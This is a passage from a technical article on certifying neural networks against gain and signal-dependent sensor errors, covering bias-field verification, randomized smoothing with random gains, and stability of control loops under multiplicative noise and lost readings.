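The 16 coefficients a_tk control the gain of every pixel. If all except a₀₀ are zero, every pixel has the same gain. For a fixed image, the result is linear in the coefficients, so one added layer can again represent the change.

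Henriksen and Lomuscio let a₀₀ vary between 1 − ε and 1 + ε and each of the other 15 coefficients between −ε/15 and ε/15. The gain can therefore differ from 1 by up to about ε near the corner where u and v are zero, and by up to 2ε at the opposite corner, where all the terms can add up.

Reducing the problem to 16 inputs makes it possible to verify much larger networks. Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, report that their tool can analyze networks with up to 11 million parameters and 6.5 million ReLU units. They applied it to networks trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and magnetic resonance images. The 2022 competition included a CIFAR-10 benchmark with the same kind of field, ε = 0.06 and a time limit of five minutes per image. Its combined networks had about 45,000 units and 16 inputs, while the competition's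 other tests on images of this size had roughly 3,100 inputs.

A network can fail verification even when a verifier is able to analyze it. Henriksen and Lomuscio measured the share of test images for which their verifier could prove that the network decides correctly under every allowed field. They compared ordinary training with two methods that include the verifier's bounds in training, one using interval propagation and the other symbolic propagation. The paper doesn't state the scale of ε, but the values are presumably percentages.

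| Images and ε | Ordinary training | Interval bounds in training | Symbolic bounds in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 65.7% | 77.8% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 5.7% | 64.9% | 75.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 0% | 35.2% | 62.9% |
| Brain scans, 1 | 97.7% | 98.1% | 97.5% |
| Brain scans, 10 | 17.4% | 92.1% | 96.1% |
| Brain scans, 40 | 0% | 44.3% | 96.6% |

A result of 0% means that the verifier proved none of the decisions stable, possibly because its bounds were too loose. It doesn't mean that a field exists that changes every decision. Training can improve the result both by making decisions more stable and by making networks easier to analyze.

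At ε = 40, training with symbolic bounds lowered accuracy on undisturbed CIFAR-10 photographs from 82.9% to 76.6%, while training with interval bounds lowered it to 46.3%. On the brain scans, symbolic bounds lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 97.4%. For the CIFAR-10 network, each pass through the training data with symbolic bounds took eight to nine times as long as in ordinary training.

These methods suit medical images, where errors often affect neighboring pixels together. In *Verification of Medical Image Classifiers under Clinically Aligned Perturbations*, DiSanto and Aghdam argue that limits on independent pixel errors have little direct relevance to such images. They say these limits are popular because they are mathematically convenient and fit existing tools well.

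### Which guarantees survive

A guarantee with a fixed error radius assumes the same maximum absolute error for every input. A 10% gain error grows with the signal, so if the signal has no upper limit, the error can exceed any fixed radius. The resulting change in output also has no fixed limit if the network's output grows in proportion to its input. A guarantee relative to the signal can still hold for all inputs. If the network has Lipschitz constant L and the relative error is at most e, the output changes by at most Le times the length of the input.

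Local guarantees still hold because the analyst fixes the input before choosing the set of errors. Each certificate therefore applies to only one input. If a verifier proves 62.9% of the decisions on a test set, that figure is an estimate of how often it will succeed on similar images, but does not guarantee anything about the next image.

Another difficulty is that a deployed system knows the faulty reading y, not the true value x. This makes no difference for additive errors, because if y is within r of x, then x is within r of y. A relative limit isn't symmetric in this way. If a positive true value has a gain error of at most e, it lies between y/(1 + e) and y/(1 − e). For a reading of 10 and a limit of 10%, the true value is between 9.09 and 11.11, so the verifier has to check a box that extends further above the reading than below it.

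This changes the result for the small network. If the true values are 10 and 1, separate gain errors below 36% can't alter the decision. If the readings are 10 and 1, the decision matches the one for the true values as long as the errors were below about 46%.

The upper limit y/(1 − e) grows rapidly as e approaches 1. At e = 90%, the true value could be ten times the reading. When a channel drops out, e is 1 and the reading is zero whatever the true value was, so the verifier has to check that channel over the sensor's whole range.

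## Do certificates based on random noise survive signal-dependent noise?

Verifiers that track bounds through every layer become slow or loose on large networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it uses only the network's decisions. It takes a majority vote over many randomly perturbed copies of the input and derives a certificate from the result. The usual certificate requires noise of the same strength at every input, so it fails when the noise depends on the signal. Randomizing the gain instead gives a certificate that covers common gain errors.

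### How randomized smoothing works

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest certificate that Gaussian noise allows if one knows only how the votes are divided. The procedure has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the input x, and record the class that the network chooses.
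2. Repeat this many times, for example 100,000. The most common class, A, is the decision of the smoothed classifier.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p_A for the probability of class A and an upper limit p_B for the probability of the runner-up.
4. Calculate the radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a Gaussian distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The smoothed decision is the same for every input within distance R of x. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 at p_A = 0.9 and 1.55 at p_A = 0.999.

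The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the original network, and it has a small chance of being wrong because the votes are a random sample. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, they show with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Stronger noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of the photographs at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3. For a 224 × 224 color photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5, a radius of 3 covers a gain error of only 1.5% when the error is the same for every pixel.

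### Where the proof requires equal noise

Suppose a sensor error δ changes the input from x to x + δ. The noisy copies are then centered on x + δ, and the proof has to show that class A still wins, using only the fact that A receives a share of at least p_A around x. It therefore has to cover the worst case, which is the network with this property that gives A the smallest share around x + δ.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from the theory of statistical tests, identifies this network. It assigns the rival class B to the noisy inputs z that are most typical of x + δ compared with x. These are the inputs where the ratio of the two probability densities is highest. If the noise has standard deviation σ₀ at x and σ₁ at x + δ, the logarithm of the ratio is

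‖z − x‖²/(2σ₀²) − ‖z − x − δ‖²/(2σ₁²) + a constant.

This step of the proof uses equal noise. If σ₀ = σ₁, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and the expression is linear in z, so the boundary between A and B is a plane perpendicular to δ. Around x + δ, A's share is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which exceeds 1/2 when ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If σ₀ and σ₁ differ, the squared terms remain, and Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) prove that the boundary is a sphere. The worst network chooses B inside the sphere when the noise is weaker at x + δ than at x, and outside it when the noise is stronger. If the noise at x + δ is 5% weaker, the center of the sphere lies in the direction of δ from x, about ten times as far away as x + δ. As the two noise levels approach each other, the center moves farther away and the sphere flattens into a plane.

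An ordinary smoothing certificate still holds for a sensor with signal-dependent noise if software adds the smoothing noise with a fixed σ. The certificate then covers any sensor error with norm below R, whatever caused it. It can fail when the votes rely on the sensor's own noise, as when a camera takes many exposures of a scene, or when an engineer chooses a different σ for each input.

The second mistake has occurred in published work. Súkeník and colleagues discuss four earlier methods that vary σ to obtain larger radii, and consider the results of three invalid because these methods choose the best σ for each test input and then use the formula for constant noise. Alfarra and colleagues, who developed one of the three, acknowledged the problem in a later version of their paper.

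### How similar the noise levels must be

For an input with N values, let ρ = σ₁/σ₀ be the ratio of the two noise levels, with σ₁ the smaller. Súkeník and colleagues prove that no certificate based on p_A alone can connect the two inputs if

ln(ρ²) + 1 − ρ² < 2 ln(1 − p_A)/N.

When ρ is close to 1, the lowest possible ratio is approximately 1 − √(−ln(1 − p_A)/N). Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore halves how far the ratio can fall below 1 before the certificate fails. The table gives the limits.

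| Images | Values N | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.99 | p_A = 0.999 | p_A = 0.99993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.946 | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.973 | 0.961 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| ImageNet | 196,608 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.993 |

If the noise is proportional to brightness, dimming a CIFAR-10 image by 5% gives a ratio of 0.95. This is below the limit of 0.953, so a certificate is impossible even when 99.9% of the votes agree. Constant noise with σ = 0.5 can certify the same dimming at the same p_A. For an image with a root-mean-square level of 0.5, the dimming is an error of length 1.39, which is within the certified radius of 1.55. With proportional noise, the corresponding formula for stronger noise also excludes images more than about 4.8% brighter.

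Photon noise is less restrictive because its standard deviation grows with the square root of the brightness. A noise ratio of 0.953 then corresponds to a brightness ratio of 0.908, so the image can be at most about 9% dimmer.

Meeting these limits is necessary for a certificate but not sufficient. They would apply even if the two inputs were at the same point and differed only in their noise. The distance between the inputs makes a certificate harder to obtain, so in practice the noise levels must be closer than the table indicates.

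### Why high dimensions make the problem worse

In high dimensions, the length of a Gaussian noise vector hardly varies. Its squared length has a mean of Nσ² and a standard deviation of √(2N)σ². For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the length is about 55.4σ with a standard deviation of 0.7σ, so nearly all noisy copies of the image lie in a thin shell around it.

If σ falls by 5%, the typical length of the noise vector falls to about 52.7 times the original σ, almost four standard deviations below its previous value. The two shells barely overlap, so a network could use the length of a single noise vector to tell the two noise levels apart. Suppose a network chooses B whenever the noise is shorter than 53.25 times the original σ. It chooses B in 0.1% of the votes at the original noise level and in about 81% when the noise is 5% weaker.

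With two values instead of 3,072, the same 5% change would raise the share of B from 0.1% to only 0.11%. The length of the noise then varies so much between samples that σ is hard to infer from it.

### A failed certificate does not mean a failed classifier

The certificate fails because p_A alone does not rule out a network whose output depends on the length of the noise. A real network may respond very differently. If the noise is exactly proportional to brightness, a gain g changes the noisy input x + σ(x)η into g(x + σ(x)η). A ReLU network without biases gives both inputs the same class, so its votes are identical at every brightness, even though the smoothing theorem can't certify a 5% change in brightness.

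The theorem also assumes that noise is equally strong in all pixels, whereas multiplicative noise is stronger in bright pixels. The theorem's limits still apply when the brightness of every pixel changes by the same factor. Dividing each pixel by its original brightness makes the noise equal everywhere, and this rescaling doesn't affect how well a worst-case network can distinguish the two noise levels. N then counts only the nonzero pixels.

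Dimming a single pixel changes only one noise level, so the number of pixels matters much less. But if a pixel with purely multiplicative noise drops to zero, its noise also vanishes. The pixel then reads exactly zero in every vote, and a worst-case network could detect this, so no value of p_A below 1 gives a certificate. A small amount of additive read noise prevents this result.

Súkeník and colleagues also developed a valid certificate for noise that changes slowly between inputs. They limit the relative change in σ to a rate r per unit of distance and calculate the radius from the worst noise levels this rate allows. In their main experiments, σ depended on the distance to the 20 nearest training images, and r was 0.01 or 0.02. The method certified more images than constant noise did at a base σ of 0.12 or 0.25, but was generally worse at 0.5.

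Noise proportional to the length of the image changes faster than this. Its rate is 1/‖x‖, which is 0.036 for an image of length 27.7 and 0.36 for an image a tenth as bright. Slowly varying noise is therefore a poor model for a purely multiplicative error, especially in dark images.

### Randomizing the gain instead

A better approach for gain errors is to randomize the gain. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (Muravev and Petiushko, 2021) develops this method for any transformation whose parameters multiply when it is applied twice. Suppose the sensor multiplies all readings x by an unknown common gain γ. Before each vote, the software multiplies the sensor's output by a random gain β, so the network receives βγx. The fault therefore changes the distribution of only one number, from that of β to that of βγ, no matter how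 many pixels there are.

Muravev and Petiushko draw β from a Rayleigh distribution, which is the distribution of the length of a two-dimensional Gaussian vector. It produces only positive gains. If its median is 1, the probability that β is below z is

F(z) = 1 − 2^(−z²).

When the sensor gain γ is above 1, large total gains become more likely. The worst network therefore outputs A when the total gain is below some threshold t and B when it is above. It must output A with probability p_A when the sensor is correct, so F(t) = p_A, which gives t = √(−log₂(1 − p_A)).

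When the sensor has gain γ, this network chooses A if βγ < t, or β < t/γ. Because β has a median of 1, A wins more than half the votes exactly when t/γ is above 1. The upper limit of the certificate is therefore t itself. For γ below 1, the worst network chooses A above a threshold, and the same argument gives the lower limit. With p_B = 1 − p_A, the certificate covers

√(−log₂ p_A) < γ < √(−log₂(1 − p_A)).

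At p_A = 0.9, this is the interval from 0.39 to 1.82. The limits don't depend on the image's brightness or number of pixels.

As with relative error limits, a deployed system has to center this interval on the reading. A certificate that holds from 0.39 to 1.82 times the reading covers sensor gains from 1/1.82 to 1/0.39, or 0.55 to 2.56.

The software must also apply the random gain before standardization, because a real gain error acts on the raw readings.

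### Gaussian noise in the logarithm of the gain

Another way to randomize the gain is to give its logarithm a Gaussian distribution. The sensor's gain error then adds ln γ to this single random number. If ln β has a standard deviation of s, the formula of Cohen and colleagues gives

|ln γ| < sΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof now works because s is the same for every input. The table compares the two distributions with the standard deviation of ln β set to 0.64 in both, the value for the Rayleigh distribution.

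| p_A | Rayleigh gain | Gaussian log-gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.86 to 1.15 | 0.85 to 1.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.57 to 1.52 | 0.58 to 1.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.39 to 1.82 | 0.44 to 2.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.12 to 2.58 | 0.22 to 4.45 |
| 0.999 | 0.04 to 3.16 | 0.14 to 7.25 |

For p_A of 0.8 or more, Rayleigh smoothing covers stronger dimming and Gaussian smoothing covers stronger brightening. The table cannot show which is better for a particular network, because p_A depends on the smoothing distribution. The gain exceeds 2 in 6% of the votes when it follows a Rayleigh distribution, compared with 14% when its logarithm is Gaussian, so a network that handles very bright inputs poorly may have a higher p_A with Rayleigh smoothing.

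The spread of the Gaussian version is also adjustable, so an engineer who expects only small gain errors can choose a small s, which makes the noisy inputs easier to classify. With the Rayleigh distribution, setting the median to 1 fixes the spread.

### Gain and offset errors together

Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, extend randomized smoothing to many kinds of image change, including a common gain combined with a common offset. They write the change as e^k(x + b), where e^k is the gain and b is the offset. If a sensor applies k and b, and the software then applies random values k′ and b′, the network receives

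e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′).

The log-gains add, but the sensor's gain rescales the random offset b′. If the sensor dims the image by 20%, the offset's standard deviation is 25% larger relative to x. Input-dependent noise causes the same difficulty, but here it affects only one random number instead of 3,072.

Li and colleagues first calculate how far the changed spread could lower p_A. By their formula, a 20% reduction in gain could lower p_A from 0.99 to 0.96. They then apply the usual Gaussian argument. If k′ and b′ both have standard deviations of 0.2, the certificate covers this gain error together with any offset b up to 0.34 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. In 3,072 dimensions, a 25% change in the noise level would have ruled out any certificate.

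The tests used 500 images from each of three datasets, with 100,000 votes per image. The table gives the share of images that the smoothed network classified correctly with a certificate, and the accuracy of both networks against attacks that searched for the worst gain and offset. The offsets are percentages of the full brightness scale.

| Images | Gain and offset errors up to | Certified | Smoothed network under attack | Ordinary network under attack |
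|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% | 97.6% | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 82.4% | 85.8% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet | 40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |

The certified share is close to the accuracy under attack, so few images that the smoothed network classifies reliably lack a certificate. Part of the difference between the networks comes from training, because Li and colleagues trained the smoothed networks on randomly changed images and the ordinary ones only on clean images.

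### Why clipping, rounding and zeros cause trouble

Gain smoothing relies on the rule that applying a gain γ and then a gain β has the same effect as applying the gain βγ once. Real sensors can break this rule by clipping. Suppose a pixel has a true value of 0.8, and the sensor doubles it to 1.6 but clips the result to 1. A random gain of 0.5 then gives 0.5, but the rule requires 0.8 because the combined gain is 1.

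Rounding also loses information. On the 8-bit scale from 0 to 255, a sensor with a gain of 0.1 records a pixel of brightness 57 as 6 instead of 5.7. A later random gain of 10 turns this into 60, not the original 57. A pixel of brightness 4 becomes 0, and no later gain can restore it.

A gain of zero obeys the composition rule but violates another condition of the proof by Li and colleagues, which is that different random parameters must remain different after the sensor's change. If γ is zero, every random β gives the same black image, so no certificate can cover a complete dropout. This is why the lower limit of the Rayleigh interval stays above zero for every p_A below 1. Gain smoothing alone also doesn't cover an offset in a pixel that is truly zero.

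Muravev and Petiushko measured how much rounding weakens certificates for gamma correction, which raises each pixel value between 0 and 1 to the power γ. Applying two corrections in succession multiplies their exponents, because (x^γ)^β = x^(γβ), so the same theorem applies. Gamma correction multiplies the logarithm of each pixel value by γ, whereas a gain error multiplies the value itself.

The version without rounding used 1,000 votes per image. The version with 8-bit rounding needed a second layer of smoothing. For every random exponent, it first took a vote over 50 copies with Gaussian noise, which makes the result insensitive to small rounding errors, and then took a vote over 20 or 40 exponents.

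| Images | Rounding | Range of γ | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.154 to 2.44 | 81% |
| ImageNet | None | 0.100 to 2.68 | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 0.86 to 1.15 | 18% to 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8-bit | 0.71 to 1.33 | 13% to 20% |

The higher values with rounding come from allowing an error probability of 1% instead of 0.1% in the votes and, in the narrower range, also from using 40 exponents instead of 20. The loss is even larger than it appears from the percentages, because the ranges with rounding are much narrower.

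Much of this loss comes from the method rather than from visible damage to the images. The rounding estimate holds with a probability of only 90%, so Muravev and Petiushko subtract the 10% chance of failure from p_A, along with smaller sources of error, for a total of 0.11 at the stricter setting. Forty unanimous votes show only that p_A is at least 0.84. Subtracting 0.11 leaves 0.73, which gives an interval from 0.67 to 1.37. With a single dissenting vote, the interval would be too narrow to cover the range from 0.71 to 1.33. More votes would help, but each one requires 50 evaluations of the network.

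In their tests, the smoothed network without rounding withstood almost the same range of gamma corrections as the same network without the vote. The random corrections during training had made the network robust, and smoothing added a proof but required many more evaluations.

Another method by Li and colleagues can handle clipping and rounding without the composition rule. They developed it for rotations, where interpolation between pixels causes a similar problem. It certifies a set of sample images with ordinary Gaussian smoothing, then checks that every image in between lies within the certified radius of a sample.

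The same idea works for a common gain if the true image is known. For an image of length 27.7, applying gains from 0.9 to 1.1 produces a line of images 5.5 long. If every sample has a certified radius of 0.5, six samples can cover the line. Clipping cannot increase the distance between two images, so it doesn't require more samples. Rounding to 8 bits moves an image of 3,072 values by at most 0.11, which raises the number of samples to eight. This calculation can't start from a clipped reading, because many true images could have produced it.

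### A separate gain for each channel

Both kinds of gain smoothing extend to sensors whose channels have separate gain errors, but the number of channels then matters again. Muravev and Petiushko prove a version of their theorem for n independent Rayleigh gains. If all the gains fall by the same factor, the proof compares sums of squared Rayleigh variables. Such a sum behaves like the squared length of Gaussian noise in 2n dimensions, and that noise concentrates on a thin shell.

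With Gaussian log-gains, the certificate covers all sets of gains for which

√(Σ(ln γ_i)²) < sΦ⁻¹(p_A).

If all n gains are wrong by the same factor γ, the left side is √n|ln γ|, so the allowed range of γ shrinks as n increases. The table uses both formulas to give the smallest γ that each certificate allows at p_A = 0.999, with the same spread of 0.64 as before.

| Separate random gains | Rayleigh | Gaussian log-gain |
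|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 3,072 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

When every value in a CIFAR-10 image has its own random gain, the certificate covers uniform dimming of only about 3% or 4%. An engineer should therefore use as few random gains as the hardware allows. For example, if one amplifier serves each row of pixels, a 32 × 32 image needs 32 gains per color.

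The certificate is much stronger when few channels are faulty. If only one gain is wrong, the logarithms of the others are zero, so the faulty channel has the same range as in the first row of the table, regardless of the number of channels. But the network must still reach a p_A of 0.999 while every channel has its own random gain. This is harder than with a single common gain because separate gains distort the proportions of the input.

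## What changes when the faulty reading feeds back into control?

When a network only classifies inputs, a sensor error affects a single decision. In a control system, the network's output changes what the sensor measures next, so an error can carry into later readings and grow. For example, a drone that misreads its tilt corrects by the wrong amount and then measures the resulting tilt.

The simplest model has a single number x, the deviation from a target, which changes in each time step to

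x′ = ax + bu.

Without control, the deviation x is multiplied by a in every step, so the system is unstable if a is above 1. The controller applies an action u, equal to −k times the sensor reading, and b is the strength of that action. If the reading is correct, x′ = (a − bk)x, and the deviation shrinks whenever |a − bk| is below 1. The examples below use a = 1.5 and b = 1, so k must lie between 0.5 and 2.5.

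### Additive noise and gain noise in the loop

Suppose the sensor reads x + n, where n is independent noise with mean zero and variance s². Then x′ = (a − bk)x − bkn, and the variance v of the deviation becomes

v′ = (a − bk)²v + b²k²s².

Whenever |a − bk| is below 1, the variance settles at b²k²s²/(1 − (a − bk)²). With k = 1, this is 1.33s². Stronger noise increases the deviation proportionally, but it can't make a stable system unstable.

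With gain noise, the sensor reads (1 + ε)x, where ε has mean zero and variance σ² and takes a new, independent value in each step. The deviation becomes (a − bk − bkε)x, and its mean square is multiplied in each step by

(a − bk)² + b²k²σ².

The system is mean-square stable if this factor is below 1. The same condition determines whether the variance stays bounded if the sensor also has additive noise. The size of the multiplicative noise therefore affects stability. With k = 2 and σ = 0.5, the average deviation halves and changes sign at each step, but the mean square grows by 25%. After 20 steps, the average is about a millionth of its initial value, while the mean square is 87 times its initial value.

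Strong feedback corrects more of the deviation but also amplifies more of the gain noise. The factor is smallest at bk = a/(1 + σ²), where it equals a²σ²/(1 + σ²). This is below 1 only if

a² < 1 + 1/σ².

For a = 1.5, the standard deviation of the gain noise must therefore be below 0.89. The table shows how the range of usable controllers shrinks as the noise approaches this limit.

| Gain noise σ | Values of k that keep the variance bounded | Best k | Mean-square factor at best k |
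|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 to 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 to 2.24 | 1.38 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 to 1.86 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 to 1.19 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.83 | 1.01 |

A second sensor helps only if its gain noise is independent of the first sensor's. Averaging two such sensors halves σ², which raises the limit for each sensor's standard deviation from 0.89 to 1.26.

### Fixed errors in the loop

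A fixed offset o moves the point where the system settles but doesn't affect its stability. In the example with k = 1.2, an offset of 0.1 leaves a permanent deviation of −0.17, which is larger in magnitude than the offset.

*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults For a PEM Electrolyzer* (Ait Ziane, Zasadzinski and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of fault in a device that makes hydrogen from water. The rate of production depends on the electric current, so the controller adjusts the current until the measured current matches a target. With 2 A added to the reading, the controller brought the reading back to the target and left the true current 2 A too low. The loop stayed stable, and the reading alone gave no sign of a lasting error.

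If the reading were 10% too low instead, the same controller would raise the true current to 11% above the target, because 0.9 × 1.11 is about 1. This assumes that the loop remains stable, but a gain error can make it unstable. In the scalar example with k = 1.2, a fixed gain g changes the multiplier to 1.5 − 1.2g, so the system is stable only if g is between 0.42 and 2.08. Of the scale factors that Balaban and colleagues collected, all those in the upper range, 2.5 to 4.8, would make this system unstable, as would the lowest ones, between 0.3 and 0.42.

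Stability under random gain noise also guarantees some tolerance of fixed errors. In *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019) prove that if a system whose multiplier has mean m and variance α is mean-square stable, it remains stable when the random part is replaced by any constant of magnitude up to √(m² + α) − |m|. With k = 1.2 and σ = 0.5, m is 0.3 and α is 0.36, so the bound is 0.37, which corresponds to a fixed gain error of 31% in either direction. This guarantee is conservative, since the exact limits are −58% and +108%.

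### When the system itself is uncertain

The limit on gain noise belongs to a more general result, the uncertainty threshold principle. Ding, Peres and colleagues (2016), in *When Multiplicative Noise Stymies Control*, describe it as a limit for systems in which the growth factor and the strength of the control are both random. For one variable, it follows from the stability equations of Gravell and colleagues. If a has variance α and b has variance β, the mean square is multiplied by

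(a − bk)² + α + βk².

At the best k, this factor equals α + a²β/(b² + β), which must be below 1. Setting α = 0 and β = b²σ² gives the earlier limit, because gain noise in the sensor and in the actuator both multiply the term bkx by 1 + ε. With σ = 0.5 and a = 1.5, gain noise in the sensor or actuator contributes 0.45, so α must be below 0.55. If α is 1 or more, no choice of k works, because the controller can't cancel random growth that shows up in its measurements only after it has acted.

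For several variables, Gravell and colleagues replace the factor with a matrix that describes how the state's covariance changes in one step. The system is mean-square stable exactly when every eigenvalue of this matrix has an absolute value below 1. Checking only the average system isn't enough, because its eigenvalues leave out the noise terms.

### Lost measurements

Suppose each reading arrives with probability p, independently of the others, and the controller receives zero when it doesn't. Dividing the readings by p corrects their average and leaves a relative error with variance

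σ² = (1 − p)/p.

Substituting this into a² < 1 + 1/σ² gives

a² < 1/(1 − p).

The best controller cancels the deviation completely whenever it receives a reading, so the deviation grows only during outages, by a factor of a per step. If each reading arrives with probability p, the mean square deviation is multiplied by (1 − p)a² per step, and this factor must be below 1 to keep the deviation from growing. For a = 1.5, more than 56% of the readings must therefore arrive.

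No controller can do better than this, however complex. Before the first reading arrives, the controller has no information about the initial deviation, and the variance it causes grows by a factor of a² in each step. The probability that no reading has arrived after n steps is (1 − p)ⁿ. These cases alone contribute (1 − p)ⁿa²ⁿ times the initial variance to the mean square, which grows without limit if a² exceeds 1/(1 − p).

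The formula assumes independent losses, but a radio link often fails for several steps in a row. If an outage continues from one step to the next with probability q, the variance stays bounded only if a²q is below 1. For a = 1.5, q must be below 0.44. A link that loses 10% of its readings in outages averaging two steps has q = 0.5, so the variance grows without bound. If the same 10% were lost independently, q would be 0.1, well below the limit. The average loss rate is therefore a poor specification for a link that carries feedback.

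### Fading and mistimed readings

If the controller knows only the average of a fading link's gain h, the relative error has variance σ² = var(h)/mean(h)². For a positive gain with a Rayleigh distribution, σ² is 4/π − 1, or about 0.27, so linear control works for a up to about 2.16. This calculation again requires a new, independent gain at each step.

Control becomes much harder if the link also reverses the sign of the signal at random, so that h has a mean of zero. Ding and colleagues prove that no linear controller can then keep the variance bounded when a is above 1, even if it uses all past readings. They also construct a nonlinear controller that does so for some values of a slightly above 1 by comparing successive readings.

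Poor timing can cause gain noise even when the sensor is accurate. Ding and colleagues give the example of a quantity that grows exponentially between measurements. If the sensor samples late, the reading is too high because the quantity has kept growing. When the quantity grows by a factor of 1.5 per step, a delay of a tenth of a step makes the reading 4% too high, however large the quantity is. Random variation in the delay therefore acts as multiplicative noise.

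### Why large deviations are more common than the variance suggests

With additive Gaussian noise alone, the deviation of a stable linear system is Gaussian, so very large values are extremely rare. Gain noise changes the shape of the distribution because a few large gains in a row multiply together, amplifying the new deviations that the additive noise keeps adding. Probability theorists call this a Kesten process.

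Let A be the random number that multiplies the deviation in one step. If the average of log|A| is negative but |A| sometimes exceeds 1, the probability of a deviation larger than t typically falls in proportion to t^(−κ), where κ is the positive solution of

E|A|^κ = 1.

This is a power law, and it falls far more slowly than a Gaussian tail. The average of |x|^p is infinite for every p ≥ κ, so the variance is finite only if κ is above 2, which is the mean-square condition again.

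When measurements can be lost, each additional lost reading makes the deviation 1.5 times as large and has probability 1 − p, so κ = −ln(1 − p)/ln 1.5. At p = 0.8, κ is about 4.0, so the variance is finite, but it is a poor guide to how often large deviations occur. If a Gaussian disturbance with standard deviation 1 also enters at every step, the deviation has a standard deviation of 1.35. Its magnitude exceeds five times that value about once in 490 steps, whereas a Gaussian distribution with the same variance would do so once in 1.7 million steps.

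At p = 0.5, κ is 1.7 and the variance is infinite, although half of all steps still begin with a successful correction. The variance estimated from a simulation would be finite because the run is finite, but it would keep jumping upward as longer outages occurred. An engineer testing such a system should therefore measure how often the deviation exceeds a dangerous limit rather than rely on a variance estimated from a short run.

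Large deviations matter especially for neural network controllers, because their outputs usually have a maximum. Suppose u can't exceed 10 in either direction. Once |x| is above 20, even the strongest correction leaves a deviation at least as large as before, and the system can recover only if a disturbance happens to push it back. In the example with p = 0.8, the deviation exceeds 20 in about one step in 32,000 even with an unlimited actuator, which at 100 steps per second is about once every five minutes on average. Under the Gaussian estimate, this limit is almost 15 standard deviations away, so the deviation would practically never reach it.

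### Can a nonlinear controller do better?

The limit a² < 1 + 1/σ² applies to controllers that multiply the latest reading by a constant k. Ding and colleagues tested whether a more complex controller could exceed it when the sensor's gain has a continuous distribution. They first proved that memory alone doesn't help, because any linear combination of past readings leaves a mean square at least as large as the best fixed k does.

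A nonlinear controller with memory can do slightly better than a linear one. Ding and colleagues' controller adds a small correction to the linear controller's output in every second step. The current reading determines the correction's sign, and its size is proportional to the previous reading. For Gaussian gain noise with σ = 1, this raises the largest tolerable a from 1.4142 to at least 1.4158, which proves that the linear limit doesn't apply to all controllers. A neural network that receives several past readings could in principle exceed it too.

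Ding and colleagues also proved that every controller has a limit on the a it can handle. For Gaussian gain noise and many other continuous distributions, if a is large enough, the probability that the deviation leaves any fixed range approaches 1. In the proof, they gave the controller extra information about the size of the deviation and showed that it still couldn't learn the true value fast enough. The proof doesn't give a value for this limit, so the best possible controller for σ = 1 remains unknown.

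The answer also depends on the definition of stability. A weaker definition requires only that, for any chosen probability below 1, the deviation stays within some fixed range with at least that probability, even if its variance is infinite. Ding and colleagues derive a limit for this definition from the average logarithm of the multiplier. With σ = 1, their formula gives a maximum a of about 2.56 for controllers that multiply the latest reading by a constant, compared with 1.41 when the variance must stay bounded. When a is between these values and additive noise is present, the system is usually near its target, but its deviation has infinite variance.

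Actuator noise is simpler because the controller still measures x exactly. According to Gravell and colleagues, the best controller is then linear whenever the cost is quadratic, so the limit a² < 1 + 1/σ² applies to all controllers. Sensor noise gives the same formula for linear feedback, but there a nonlinear controller can do better.

### Learning a controller under gain noise

A learned controller may have been trained without gain noise. The table shows how much this can raise the control cost in the scalar system when the actuator's gain is noisy. The control cost is the expected sum of x² + u² over all future steps, starting from a deviation with variance 1. Without noise, the best controller has k = 1.09.

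| Gain noise σ | Cost with k = 1.09 | Best k for this noise | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 | 1.09 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 0.88 | 15 |
| 0.85 | infinite | 0.85 | 31 |

At moderate noise, a controller designed without accounting for noise performs almost as well as the best one. Near the stability limit, its loss is twice that of the best controller, and it then fails at noise levels where a slightly weaker controller would still work. Training without noise is therefore risky mainly when the system is close to instability.

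Gravell and colleagues studied whether policy gradient can find the best controller under multiplicative noise. This reinforcement learning method repeatedly adjusts the controller's parameters in the direction that lowers the cost. They proved that in their setting the method can't get stuck at a poor solution, even though the cost isn't convex when the system has several variables. The difference between the current cost and the lowest possible cost is at most a constant times the squared length of the gradient, so the gradient is zero only at the best controller.

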